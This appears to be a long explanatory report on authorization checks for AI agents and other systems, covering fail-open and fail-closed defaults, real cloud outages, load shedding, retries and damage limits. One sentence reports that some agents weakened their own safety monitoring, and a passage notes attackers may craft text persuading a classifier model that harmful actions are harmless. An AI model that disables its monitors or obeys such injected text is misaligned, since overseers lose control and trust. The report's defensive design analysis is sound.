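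One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that makes payments. Its design has four parts: the agent, a service that applies the policy, an interface that accepts or rejects the payment, and the connection to the ledger. The diagram shows a separate authorizer regardless of who controls these parts. If one team administers all four and can update them, there is only one trust domain, and whoever controls it can make a payment without an outside decision. If the interface and the ledger connection have their own administrators and their own updates, a payment must involve two trust domains.

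Requiring several people to approve an action can be just as misleading. A company might require approval from two of three people, but a department that can reset all three people's passwords can supply both approvals itself.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to a design for their own company's signing device. An ordinary signature needs five domains: the computer that sends the command, the user, a cloud service, a unit that checks the user's and the service's signatures, and a secure chip that signs. But the source code they examined had an update route that let the computer replace the certificates the checking unit uses to recognize the user and the cloud service. The computer could then produce both of their signatures itself, so three domains would be enough, even though the unit would still be checking signatures. Wu and colleagues found this by reading code and documents,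 so devices in use may not have the same weakness.

Faramesh's authorizer uses fixed rules instead of the agent's language model, so an error in the model's reasoning does not automatically affect the authorizer. But the authorizer is no longer independent if the agent has a password that lets it edit the rules. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

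A proposer and an authorizer owned by different companies can still make the same mistake if they use the same language model or the same faulty data. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their method rules this out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. In CrowdStrike's case, the faulty rule and the program that checked it relied on the same wrong count of inputs.

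A simple calculation shows how much protection this can cost. Let e be the share of proposals that are dangerous, m the share of these that an independent authorizer would miss, and c the share that come from a mistake the authorizer also makes. The share of all proposals that are dangerous and get through is

e × [c + (1 − c) × m].

Suppose agents make a million proposals a day, 1% of them are dangerous, and the authorizer misses a tenth of the dangerous ones when it shares no mistakes with the proposer. Then 1,000 dangerous actions get through each day. If half of the dangerous proposals come from mistakes that the authorizer shares, 5,500 get through. If all of them do, all 10,000 get through.

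Shared mistakes can also make the failure abrupt, because c can change suddenly. Imagine that an agent and its authorizer both read customers' spending limits from the same database, and a faulty update adds two zeros to every limit. The agent starts proposing payments that are far too large, and the authorizer approves them because they are within the limits in the database. A check that had worked for months fails as soon as the update arrives, and no alarm sounds because the two parts agree. If the authorizer had its own copy of the limits, managed by different administrators and updated separately, it would refuse the payments, and the sudden rise in refusals would alert someone to the fault.

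## What happens when the authorizing part is itself overloaded or unavailable?

If a program checks every action, every action depends on that program. The computer that runs it can crash, lose its data or fall behind. The designer therefore has to decide whether the check should fail closed, which stops waiting actions, or fail open, which lets them go ahead unchecked.

### What a shared check costs

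Suppose a service is up 99.99% of the time, which is all but 53 minutes a year, and its authorizer is up 99.9% of the time, all but about 8.8 hours. If the check fails closed, customers can use the service only when both are working. If the two fail independently, the share of time this happens is

0.9999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9989, or 99.89%.

Suppose a service is available 99.99% of the time, the check that authorizes its actions is available 99.9% of the time, and the two fail independently. If the check fails closed, the service stops whenever the check is down. This results in about 9.6 hours of downtime a year, eleven times as much as the service would have alone. If the check fails open, the service stays at 99.99%, but its actions go unchecked for nearly 8.8 hours a year.

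Sharing an authorizer also makes services fail together. Suppose a company has 50 services, and each loses 8.8 hours a year because its authorizer fails closed. If each service has its own authorizer and the authorizers fail independently, an outage usually stops one service while the other 49 keep running. If all 50 share one authorizer, each service has the same yearly downtime, but every authorizer outage stops the whole company at once.

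### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents out computing services, which customers' programs use through interfaces called APIs. Software called Service Control checks the programs' requests against Google's policies, including quotas, which are limits on each customer's use. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report, which explains how Service Control crashed around the world.

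On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers released the code one region at a time to catch problems, but the new check ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with accidental blank fields entered the database. Like CrowdStrike, Google released its code gradually but not the data that could crash it, which it copies worldwide within seconds because quotas apply globally. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

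Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had switched off the new check everywhere, using a "red button" they had built for that purpose. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read. The copies lacked randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random and increasingly long time before each retry. Engineers had to slow the restarts down, and full recovery in Google's Iowa region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

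Google's public status page was down too, so the first notice to customers appeared about an hour after the crashes began. According to BTW Media, Google reported that the outage had no direct effect on existing streaming and infrastructure resources. The errors affected programs that sent new API requests.

Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can keep serving requests when one check breaks. The isolation is essential because a crashed program cannot apply its own fail-open rule. Failing open suits the quota check that caused this outage. If that check stops for 40 minutes, some customers exceed their allowance, and Google can restrict them later. An identity check that fails open may let strangers read a customer's private files, which nobody can undo.

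### Cloudflare's two defaults on the same day

The outage soon reached Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites. Many of its products keep settings and identity information in a storage system called Workers KV, which relied partly on an outside provider. That provider was Google Cloud, according to the headline of CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages*. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed during an outage of nearly two and a half hours.

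Cloudflare had designed Access, which verifies people's identity before they reach their company's applications, to fail closed, so every identity-based login failed. The company made the opposite choice for Turnstile, which tests whether a website's visitor is human. Engineers used kill switches to skip the failing step and let visitors proceed. Visitors who pass the test receive a token, and while the kill switches were on, the same token could be used more than once. An attacker might have exploited this, although a bot still had to pass the test to get a token. The two choices are consistent, since a stranger in a company's payroll system could do far more harm than extra automated visits to a website.

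A fail-closed rule may not last through a long outage. After about 75 minutes, Cloudflare's engineers started work on relaxing the identity rules in Gateway, which filters companies' internet traffic, so that it would no longer need Workers KV. Cloudflare also had an emergency override for disconnecting devices from WARP, its secure connection software, but that also depended on Workers KV, so it failed too.

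### When the authorizer is only slow

In September 2025, a bug in Cloudflare's dashboard, where customers change their settings, overloaded the company's Tenant Service, which helps authorize API requests. The dashboard called the service many times when once was enough, and when the service failed, API requests failed too. Cloudflare (2025) reports that adding capacity brought the API back to 98% availability within 20 minutes, but the dashboard stayed down. When engineers restarted the Tenant Service, everyone's dashboard tried to log in again at once, destabilizing the API again. Customers' websites stayed up because Cloudflare delivers them through a separate part of its network.

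A program that asks for permission cannot wait forever, so it also needs a rule for late answers. Take an authorizer that can complete 100 checks a second, and suppose that each caller waits half a second and never retries. In the simple queue described earlier, the share of answers that arrive too late is

e^(−0.5 × (100 − load)).

| Checks requested per second | Answers that arrive too late |
|---|---|
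| 50 | almost none |
| 90 | 0.7% |
| 95 | 8% |
| 99 | 61% |

At a load of 99, 61% of the authorizer's answers arrive late. If the system treats late answers as refusals, it blocks those actions, and callers that ask again can start a retry storm. Treating late answers as permission lets the actions go ahead unchecked, so anyone who can flood the authorizer with requests can largely disable it.

Microsoft runs a filter for harmful content alongside the language models on its Azure service. According to its documentation, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message. A developer whose program ignores that message could show people unfiltered text without knowing it.

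At Google, a faulty setting in February 2026 reduced the capacity of the safety filter that serves all Gemini models. Customers received errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026), so the filter in effect failed closed. This disrupted service for developers and their customers, whereas Microsoft's rule protects the developer's service at some risk to the people who read the output.

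### Using the last known answer

After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare changed its software to use the last known good configuration when a new one is unreadable or missing, an approach it calls "fail stale". If no old configuration is available, the software fails open or closed, depending on whether Cloudflare considers reduced service better than none for that product.

When the authorizer is down, permissions saved just before the outage can be good enough. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, four of whom lose their access rights over an eight-hour working day, and the authorizer is down for two hours. Relying on the saved permissions would wrongly admit about one person, while failing closed would lock out all 10,000 employees and failing open would let in anyone.

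This works because access rights change slowly, but it would be a bad way to enforce a spending limit. An agent with a £1,000 limit and £900 already spent could keep making £100 payments, because the saved figure would still show £100 left.

An outage in Google's South Carolina region on 18 July 2025 shows how a system can run on old information for a while and then fail. According to Google's report, copied in *We are investigating elevated error rates with multiple products in us-east1* (2025), someone disconnected the wrong switch during a hardware replacement, which cut off part of the system that directs network traffic. The network failed open and kept running on saved information, and customers noticed nothing for at least 40 minutes. Then the network's layout changed and the saved information became outdated, so the network sent too much traffic over some links and lost data until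 engineers moved services elsewhere and reconnected the switch. Saved permissions carry the same risk, although this system directs traffic and does not authorize actions.

Failing closed can also lock out the people who would repair the system. Cloudflare's engineers use its own security products to reach its systems, so an outage in those products can block them. The company has built backup authorization routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. Each backup is another way to make an action happen, so an analyst using Wu and colleagues' method would have to count it when judging how independent the authorizer is.

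### Fallbacks that widen access

Sometimes a system fails open although nobody decided that it should. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes three faults in an enterprise AI platform, none of which involved an attacker.

In the first case, the platform was supposed to confine each user's session to one workspace. When it could not link a session to its workspace, it fell back to a general login instead of refusing the request. The user stayed logged in and the service kept running, but later requests reached data outside the workspace. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail if the link failed.

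In the second case, the platform reported that a user had entered a workspace even when the step that set the workspace's limits had failed. People believed their work was isolated when it was not. In the third, the platform checked an add-on program's credentials but had no proof that the program itself was genuine, so an unverified version with valid credentials could have passed the check.

Only the first fault came from an attempt to keep the service running. The second was a false report of success, and the third was a missing check. Tallam groups them because each gave a person or program broader authority than intended, and nobody could see it. Each is a case of hidden decline, in authorization rather than performance, because a chart of completed requests would have shown a healthy system.

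Tallam concedes that three cases from a single system do not prove the wider theory. The sample is also one-sided, because a search for authorization faults finds systems that should have refused and misses those that refuse too often. Tallam does not want every problem to stop the work. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarize a company's liabilities, but the agent isn't authorized to read one memo. It can still summarize the other documents, with every check in place, as long as it doesn't present the summary as complete.

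### A correct refusal halfway through a task

Even a working authorizer can do harm by refusing at the wrong moment. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the authorizer has a 1% chance of refusing each one. About 18% of tasks will stop before the end. If the fifth step is a non-refundable payment, about 13% of tasks will stop after the payment has been made. Moving the payment to the end would avoid this loss, but that is not always possible. In Bhatia and Neuman's example of the flat, the deposit has to come first because it takes the flat off the market.

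Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a remedy to each permission when the system issues it. The idea comes from sagas, a database technique that pairs each step of a long process with an action to compensate for it if a later step fails. For example, a permission to reserve £500 on a customer's card would include an instruction to release the money if the application fell through. Other designers of AI agents already put such remedies in the agent's plan. Bhatia and Neuman object that when the agent hands part of the task to another company's agent, it passes on the permission but not the plan.

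No remedy can recover a non-refundable deposit. In that case, they argue, the system should ask the user before it stops and briefly summarize what is finished, what it has reversed, what is still pending and what cannot be reversed. The user could then choose between losing the deposit and handing over the bank records.

The proposal lets the customer make a decision that the security monitor would otherwise make alone. But a dishonest agency could exploit this by taking the deposit first and demanding the records afterwards, when refusing has become expensive. The customer may also be asleep when asked, or may approve the request without much thought, as many of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

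Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy recovery could make developers careless. If the system quietly reverses most mistakes, a developer has less reason to prevent them and may let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants. They would therefore count every reversal against the agent that caused it, even if nobody lost anything. So far they have only argued for these claims, and have not measured how often refusals strand people or whether easy recovery makes developers less careful.

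### Choosing a default for each action

A simple calculation can guide the choice between open and closed. Let d be the share of proposed actions during an outage that are dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous one goes through and B the harm of blocking a safe one. Failing closed does less harm on average if

d × H > (1 − d) × B.

Suppose 1% of an agent's payments are dangerous, and blocking a safe payment costs £2 in delay. The system should fail closed if a dangerous payment costs more than £198 on average. If attackers exploit the outage and the dangerous share rises to 10%, the threshold falls to £18.

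Whether people can reverse an action affects H, and urgency affects B:

| Action waiting for a check | If a bad one goes through | If a good one has to wait | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent edits a draft that has saved versions | Someone restores the old version | Work stops | Open, with a record |
| A customer's request counts towards a quota | The provider loses some capacity | The customer's business may stop | Open |
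| An employee opens confidential files | Nobody can undo the disclosure | Work stops | Recent saved permissions, otherwise closed |
| An agent deletes a live database | The data may be gone for good | Usually very little | Closed |

The formula adds up harm as if one party suffered all of it, but the company that sets the default often isn't the one harmed. When a quota check fails open, the provider bears much of the risk, which is a good reason to trust the provider's judgement about it. Readers bear the risk when a content filter fails open, though they had no part in the decision.

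Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. They could collect more sensor data or change position on their own, because these steps are low-stakes and reversible. Before a strike that risked irreversible harm, the weapon would wait a limited time for a person's authorization and abort if none came. Oktenli calls this failing "toward inaction". This default is sensible for an attack but poor for a system that protects people from an incoming missile, where people could die during the wait.

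### When stopping is dangerous

Doing nothing is safe only if the situation stays the same, which it did not at a Google data centre in the London region. On 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault cut off the site's electricity supply. A second supply line was still live outside the building, but staff had disconnected it inside for repairs. The site's batteries could last about five minutes, long enough for an automatic controller to start the diesel generators.

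The controller measured the voltage on the outside of the disconnected line and treated that supply as available, so it did not start the generators. A backup controller with the same sensors and logic made the same error. Staff then tried to switch the site remotely to another source, but the control system blocked the transfer because of the same reading. They made the switch another way, but only after the batteries had run out.

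Google Cloud reports that the main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes. Work that moved to neighbouring data centres overloaded some of their services, so customers elsewhere in the region had errors too.

The controller was working throughout but wrongly refused the transfer. A check that had stopped and failed closed would also have blocked the transfer, and the batteries would have kept draining. A data centre therefore needs a manual override that staff can use within the five minutes. Google has since corrected the controller and added manual generator starts and power transfers to the site's emergency procedure, which staff now practise twice per shift.

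## Which designs make large systems fail gradually?

A manual override, like the one staff now practise at Google's London site, helps after something has gone wrong. Engineers also try to build systems that give up a little performance early so that nobody has to rescue them later. Some of their methods stop an overload from making itself worse, and others limit how much of the system a fault or a bad action can affect. Nearly all of them cost money or take time even when nothing fails.

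### Refusing work before it is too late

A server sheds load when it rejects some requests on arrival so that it can finish the others in time. The server in the retry storm example completes 100 requests a second, and its clients time out after one second. If it never lets more than 50 requests queue, each accepted request waits at most about half a second, so it does not time out and come back as a retry.

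Rejecting a request takes some work too. If a rejection takes a tenth as much work as an answer, the server completes about 94 requests a second at a load of 150, 56 at a load of 500, and none at 1,000, where rejections use all its capacity. In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, Yanacek describes this eventual decline and says that Amazon tests its services far past the point where their useful output levels off.

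Which requests a server refuses also matters. Amazon's servers answer health checks first, because a load balancer stops sending work to a server that misses them, and the other servers then have to take its share. Yanacek recommends putting requests that finish a task ahead of requests that start one, because leaving a task half-finished wastes the capacity it has already used.

Operators often shed load to end a collapse. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports load shedding in more than 55% of documented recoveries from metastable failures, but this figure doesn't measure how often the remedy fails.

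Load shedding can hide the shortage that made it necessary. Many services start extra machines when their processors get busy. If shedding begins at the same level of processor use, the processors never get any busier and the extra machines never start. Shedding can also make response times misleading. A service that instantly rejects 60% of its requests has a very short median response time, even if it answers the rest slowly.

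A service can also do less work for each answer. When Google Search is overloaded, it searches a smaller part of its index and drops some features, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. Code that runs only in emergencies often doesn't work, so Google suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload to exercise it.

Services that each protect themselves can still fail as a group. Risvik, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HiLO*, describe a traffic spike at Microsoft's search engine Bing that lasted under ten minutes and overloaded one data centre. A shared service that runs AI models cut back its work and stayed up, but the services that depended on it kept sending it requests. Bing normally gives identical responses to about 90% of repeated queries. That share fell to about 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

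Microsoft now uses a controller called HiLO, which collects a load reading from every service. Every two minutes, it selects one of six states for the whole search product. Each state fixes in advance what every service will cut, such as the number of documents a ranking model examines, and engineers first test the states on a small share of real traffic. In January 2026, HiLO handled nine surges, the largest at 2.38 times the usual peak. Bing's relevance score fell by at most 0.425 points, compared with 1.11 in the earlier incident.

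Those events differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose. In planned tests at about twice peak load, relevance barely fell even without HiLO, although more searches came back empty. HiLO also has trouble with lasting shortages. When one data centre lacked capacity for a large model, service there switched back and forth between full and reduced for hours, until engineers added capacity. If HiLO stops, each service returns to its own rules, so Bing can stay up without it.

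### Fewer retries, further apart

Retries multiply when services call one another. In an example from *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library, a request passes through five layers and each layer tries three times, so the database at the bottom can receive 3⁵ = 243 attempts. Amazon generally prefers to retry at only one layer.

A retry budget caps the total number of retries. Suppose the clients in the retry storm may together add retries equal to 10% of their new requests. Every 100 new requests then produce at most 110 attempts, so the server recovers from any temporary overload as long as it receives fewer than about 91 new requests a second. With two retries for every request, the limit was 33. The budget therefore protects the server about as well as a large amount of spare capacity would, and costs far less, but customers see some isolated errors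 that a second attempt would have fixed.

AWS builds a similar limit into the software its customers use to call its services. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, each retry uses up tokens and each success restores some. The tokens therefore run out, and retries stop, when almost no requests are succeeding, which is when retries do the most harm.

Clients can also use exponential backoff, which means waiting longer before each successive retry. Google's Service Control lacked it in June 2025. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, adding backoff was enough to prevent the collapse. Brooker (2022) is less confident in it. Backoff helps when a few clients each wait for one request to finish before sending the next, because they then send fewer requests in total. When there are many clients, new ones keep arriving without knowing that others have backed off, so backoff only postpones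 the work. The two positions are compatible because the simulated overload was brief, while Brooker is writing about overload that lasts.

Waiting before retrying a failed request does little good if every client waits the same length of time. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 AI agents against a simulated model provider that returned a momentary error. All 100 retried after the same fixed interval and hit the provider's rate limit together on every round. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. Adding a random delay to each wait, known as jitter, spreads the retries out.

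A software circuit breaker goes further and stops all calls to a service once too many have failed. This reduces the load on the service and saves callers from waiting. But it is hard to decide what should count as failure. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) gives the example of a database that keeps customers A to H on one machine and the rest on others. If the first machine is overloaded, a breaker that trips also cuts off customers whose machines are fine, but one that doesn't trip is useless. The breaker can therefore turn a partial failure into a complete one.

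Amazon Builders' Library adds that circuit breakers are hard to test and can lengthen recovery, and it favors using tokens to limit retries. Breakers suit work that can wait. For example, Slack uses them in its internal system for testing and releasing code, where they defer or drop jobs when other services are having problems.

### Getting a model server out of a collapse

The retry-storm server processed requests from clients that had already given up. Zhang and Wang tested whether telling the server when a client gives up, so that it can cancel the work, would fix this. They did so in the experiments that had shown retries alone keeping a model server down. Cancellation did not restore service in any run where clients retried and no other control was active. Across three models, clients received only 12% to 38% of the answers they requested after the surge.

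This happened because the queue was about two minutes long, and clients gave up after two minutes. A typical retry that reached the processor did so less than half a second before its client left. The server started work on it, cancelled it when the client left, and received another retry at the back of the queue. In traces of one model, 79% to 85% of the prompt text the server processed belonged to requests it later cancelled.

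Several other controls did bring service back. They differed in what happened to the calls that had arrived during the surge itself, as these results for one model show:

| Control | Service recovered? | Surge calls answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retries limited to 10% of first attempts | Yes | 51–54% |
| At most 100 requests in the model server | Yes | 41% |
| At most 100 requests passed on, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |
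| Each retry joined to its original request | Yes | 100% |

In the last design, a program between the clients and the server lets the original request keep running and sends its answer to the retry. Nearly half of the calls made during the surge were answered after more than two minutes. The design also stopped working when the server cancelled abandoned requests immediately, because the original request was no longer running when the retry arrived. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds fixed this.

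The better control depends on whether a late answer is still useful. An agent that cannot continue its task without a reply needs one even if it is late, while a person in a live chat may prefer a quick refusal. In a further comparison, a system using a retry budget with cancellation answered 99% of later calls within two minutes. When it instead joined retries and delayed cancellation, it answered 89% in that time and the rest late.

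Huang and Liu studied how to recover from the other collapse, in which too many open agent sessions push one another's calculations out of memory. Refusing new sessions leaves the open ones competing for the same space, so Huang and Liu's method also suspends some open sessions. A gateway in front of the server can queue a session when it makes its next call. The remaining sessions then fit in memory, the server speeds up, and the gateway readmits the queued sessions one at a time.

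They compared the methods on seven sets of arrivals, each of which had collapsed the server every time:

| Action after the collapse | Recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 7 | – |
| Limit new sessions only | 1 of 7 | over 20 minutes |
| Suspend sessions when responses are slow | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Suspend sessions above a fixed number | 7 of 7 | up to 6 minutes |
| Suspend sessions when they need too much memory | 7 of 7 | under 5 minutes |

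The fixed number worked because all the sessions were alike. In another test, where long sessions followed short ones, limits of 22 and 34 sessions did not prevent a collapse, while limits of 10 and 14 made the earlier short sessions wait unnecessarily. The memory limit avoided both problems.

Suspension makes users wait longer. Under the memory limit, sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after control began took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed. Suspension also can't add capacity. With a larger model and slightly more work than the server could complete, the cache recovered but the queue kept growing. None of the simulated clients retried, so the tests do not show what happens if a suspended session times out and its client sends everything again.

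### Keeping a failure in one place

A service can also limit the damage by dividing its customers among cells, each a separate copy of the whole service. If a retry storm overwhelms one of ten equal cells, nine-tenths of the customers are unaffected, even if no operator has detected the problem yet.

Cells can't share spare capacity. Suppose each of ten cells can handle 100 requests a second and receives 70. If one customer sends 60 more, that customer's cell receives 130 and is overloaded. A single shared service with the same total capacity would receive 760 requests a second and could handle 1,000. Cells lose their isolation if they all depend on one database or receive the same faulty update at the same time.

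Staged release limits the harm from a faulty update by sending it to a small group of machines first. CrowdStrike now releases its rules this way. If the company had started with 1% of the roughly 8.5 million machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. But the early group must actually use the new code, and Google's did not before its outage of June 2025. Each stage also delays the change, which leaves machines exposed to a new attack until they receive the rule that blocks it.

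After two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare decided to release changes to its settings in stages, as it already did with its software. The first outage disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes (InfoQ, 2026). Both followed changes that reached the whole network almost at once.

In February 2026, a change made under the repair programme started an outage. The change automated the removal of customers' internet addresses, which staff had done by hand. Cloudflare (2026) automated the task because it considered manual work on live systems risky. The company announced in May, in *Code Orange* (2026), that the programme was complete.

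Automation that removes broken machines needs a limit too, in case it is wrong about which ones are broken. AWS introduced such limits after its outages of 2017 and 2025. When the automation is right, however, the limit keeps faulty machines in service. If 30 of 100 machines are faulty and the software may remove only five, 25 of the remaining 95 are faulty, and about 26% of requests go to them until a person steps in.

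Power grids disconnect some customers automatically. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators shut down to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Relays stop this by cutting off blocks of customers at preset frequencies. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, the British grid lost two large generators and many small ones. The frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, roughly 5% of demand. Everyone had power again within about 45 minutes.

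The relays select customers by district, so they also cut off Newcastle airport. They also respond only to frequency. In Ohio in August 2003, the frequency stayed close to normal during the hour when the lines were failing, so these relays would not have relieved the overloaded lines.

### Trading halts and the flash crash

Stock exchanges pause trading to break feedback loops. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Investigators from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced much of it to one fund's program for selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

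At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price had fallen 1.7% in the preceding 15 seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause gave buyers a chance to return, though a single event cannot prove it. The pause covered only that contract, and individual shares kept falling. A few traded for a penny. US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares, and later replaced them with limits on how far a price may move.

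A halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop, because traders who expect a halt hurry to sell while they can. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. It hit the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

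Bad news could explain some of that fall, but the speed of the last two points fits traders rushing to sell. The gap between the limits probably matters. The US market pauses trading after a 7% fall and again at 13%, and in March 2020 it reached the first limit on four days without reaching the second on any of them.

### Making a single action less dangerous

Slower or smaller failures do not help if one command erases the only copy of a database. A system can make such a command reversible, for example by keeping deleted records for 30 days. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for groups of AI agents. Agents write only to a disposable workspace, and a reviewer must approve their output before it enters the permanent records. Each agent's permissions expire when its task ends. Zhu has tested a prototype on small samples, so the design's performance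 at scale is unknown. The design also does not help with payments or emails, which cannot be recalled once they leave the system.

A cap on the size of an action limits the damage even when the action cannot be undone. But if the cap applies to each agent separately, the total possible loss grows with the number of agents. If each may spend £500 a day, ten agents can lose £5,000 a day and a thousand can lose £500,000. The company also needs a limit on the total, which means checking every payment against a shared counter.

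People can also approve a plan or a batch of actions instead of each step. This interrupts them less often, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But Yan's experiment with standing rules gives reason to doubt that people catch more dangerous actions this way. A plan also describes actions before the agent knows what it will find, so approval means little unless software stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

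Reserving the strictest checks for the actions that could do the most harm gives reviewers more time for those actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions a day, made up of 900 data reads, 90 low-risk changes and 10 high-risk changes. If every action needs approval, a reviewer with 480 minutes a day has about 29 seconds for each. If the data reads need no approval, the same reviewer can spend two minutes on each low-risk change and half an hour on each high-risk one.

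The design then depends on correctly sorting harmless actions from harmful ones. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could write text that persuades the model an action is harmless. It says fixed rules should determine the final classification. AWS also accepts standing approvals for routine work, provided they cover a specific command or resource and someone can revoke them. It gives no measurements of how well this design advice works.

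### The price of protection

Spare capacity protects against many kinds of trouble, but the owner pays for it every day. With two retries per request, a service that receives 90 requests a second needs capacity for 270 to be sure of recovering from any brief overload. A retry budget that limits retries to 10% of requests reduces the capacity needed to 99. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* calls such spare capacity economically infeasible for the largest AI training clusters, whose owners try to keep every machine busy.

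Cheaper protection usually depends on assumptions about what will go wrong. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle coined the term "highly optimized tolerance" for what happens when a designer tunes a system to the shocks it is likely to meet. In their main example, a forester who knows where sparks usually land can place firebreaks there and lose little timber. But the same forest burns badly if sparks land elsewhere or a firebreak has a gap.

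An invented forest shows the size of the effect. A river separates two halves of 100 hectares each, and 90% of fires start in the west. The forester can afford ten firebreaks. Each one adds a plot to its half, all plots in a half are the same size, and a fire burns one plot. The best plan puts eight firebreaks in the west and two in the east:

| Average area burned per fire | 90% of fires in the west | 90% of fires in the east |
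|---|---|---|
| Eight firebreaks west, two east | 13.3 hectares | 31.1 hectares |
| Five on each side | 16.7 hectares | 16.7 hectares |

The even layout loses 25% more than the other layout in the expected conditions, but only about half as much when the pattern reverses. Which is better depends on how sure the forester is about where the fires will start.

Retries without a budget resemble the tuned forest in that they handle isolated errors well but make a general overload worse. In Carlson and Doyle's model, optimization also makes most losses small and a few enormous, so a long record of only minor incidents is weak evidence that a tuned system is safe from a major one.

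### Which methods need an authorizer?

Servers can shed load, clients can limit their own retries, and relays can disconnect customers without anyone judging whether a particular action is wise. A trading halt likewise stops all trades, whether good or bad. Cells need no decision once engineers have built them.

Staged release needs something, usually an automatic error check, to decide whether the next group of machines should get a change. A spending cap is a very simple authorizer, and it must be outside the agent's control so that the agent can't raise it. Reversible steps can go ahead without approval, but the final deletion needs approval to be safe. Plan approval and stronger checks for riskier actions by definition require a separate authorizer.

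An authorizer itself needs protection from overload. The one that could complete 100 checks a second gave 61% of its answers too late when it received 99 requests a second. If it immediately refused nine of them and checked the other 90, fewer than 1% of its answers would be late, as long as the refused callers did not retry at once.
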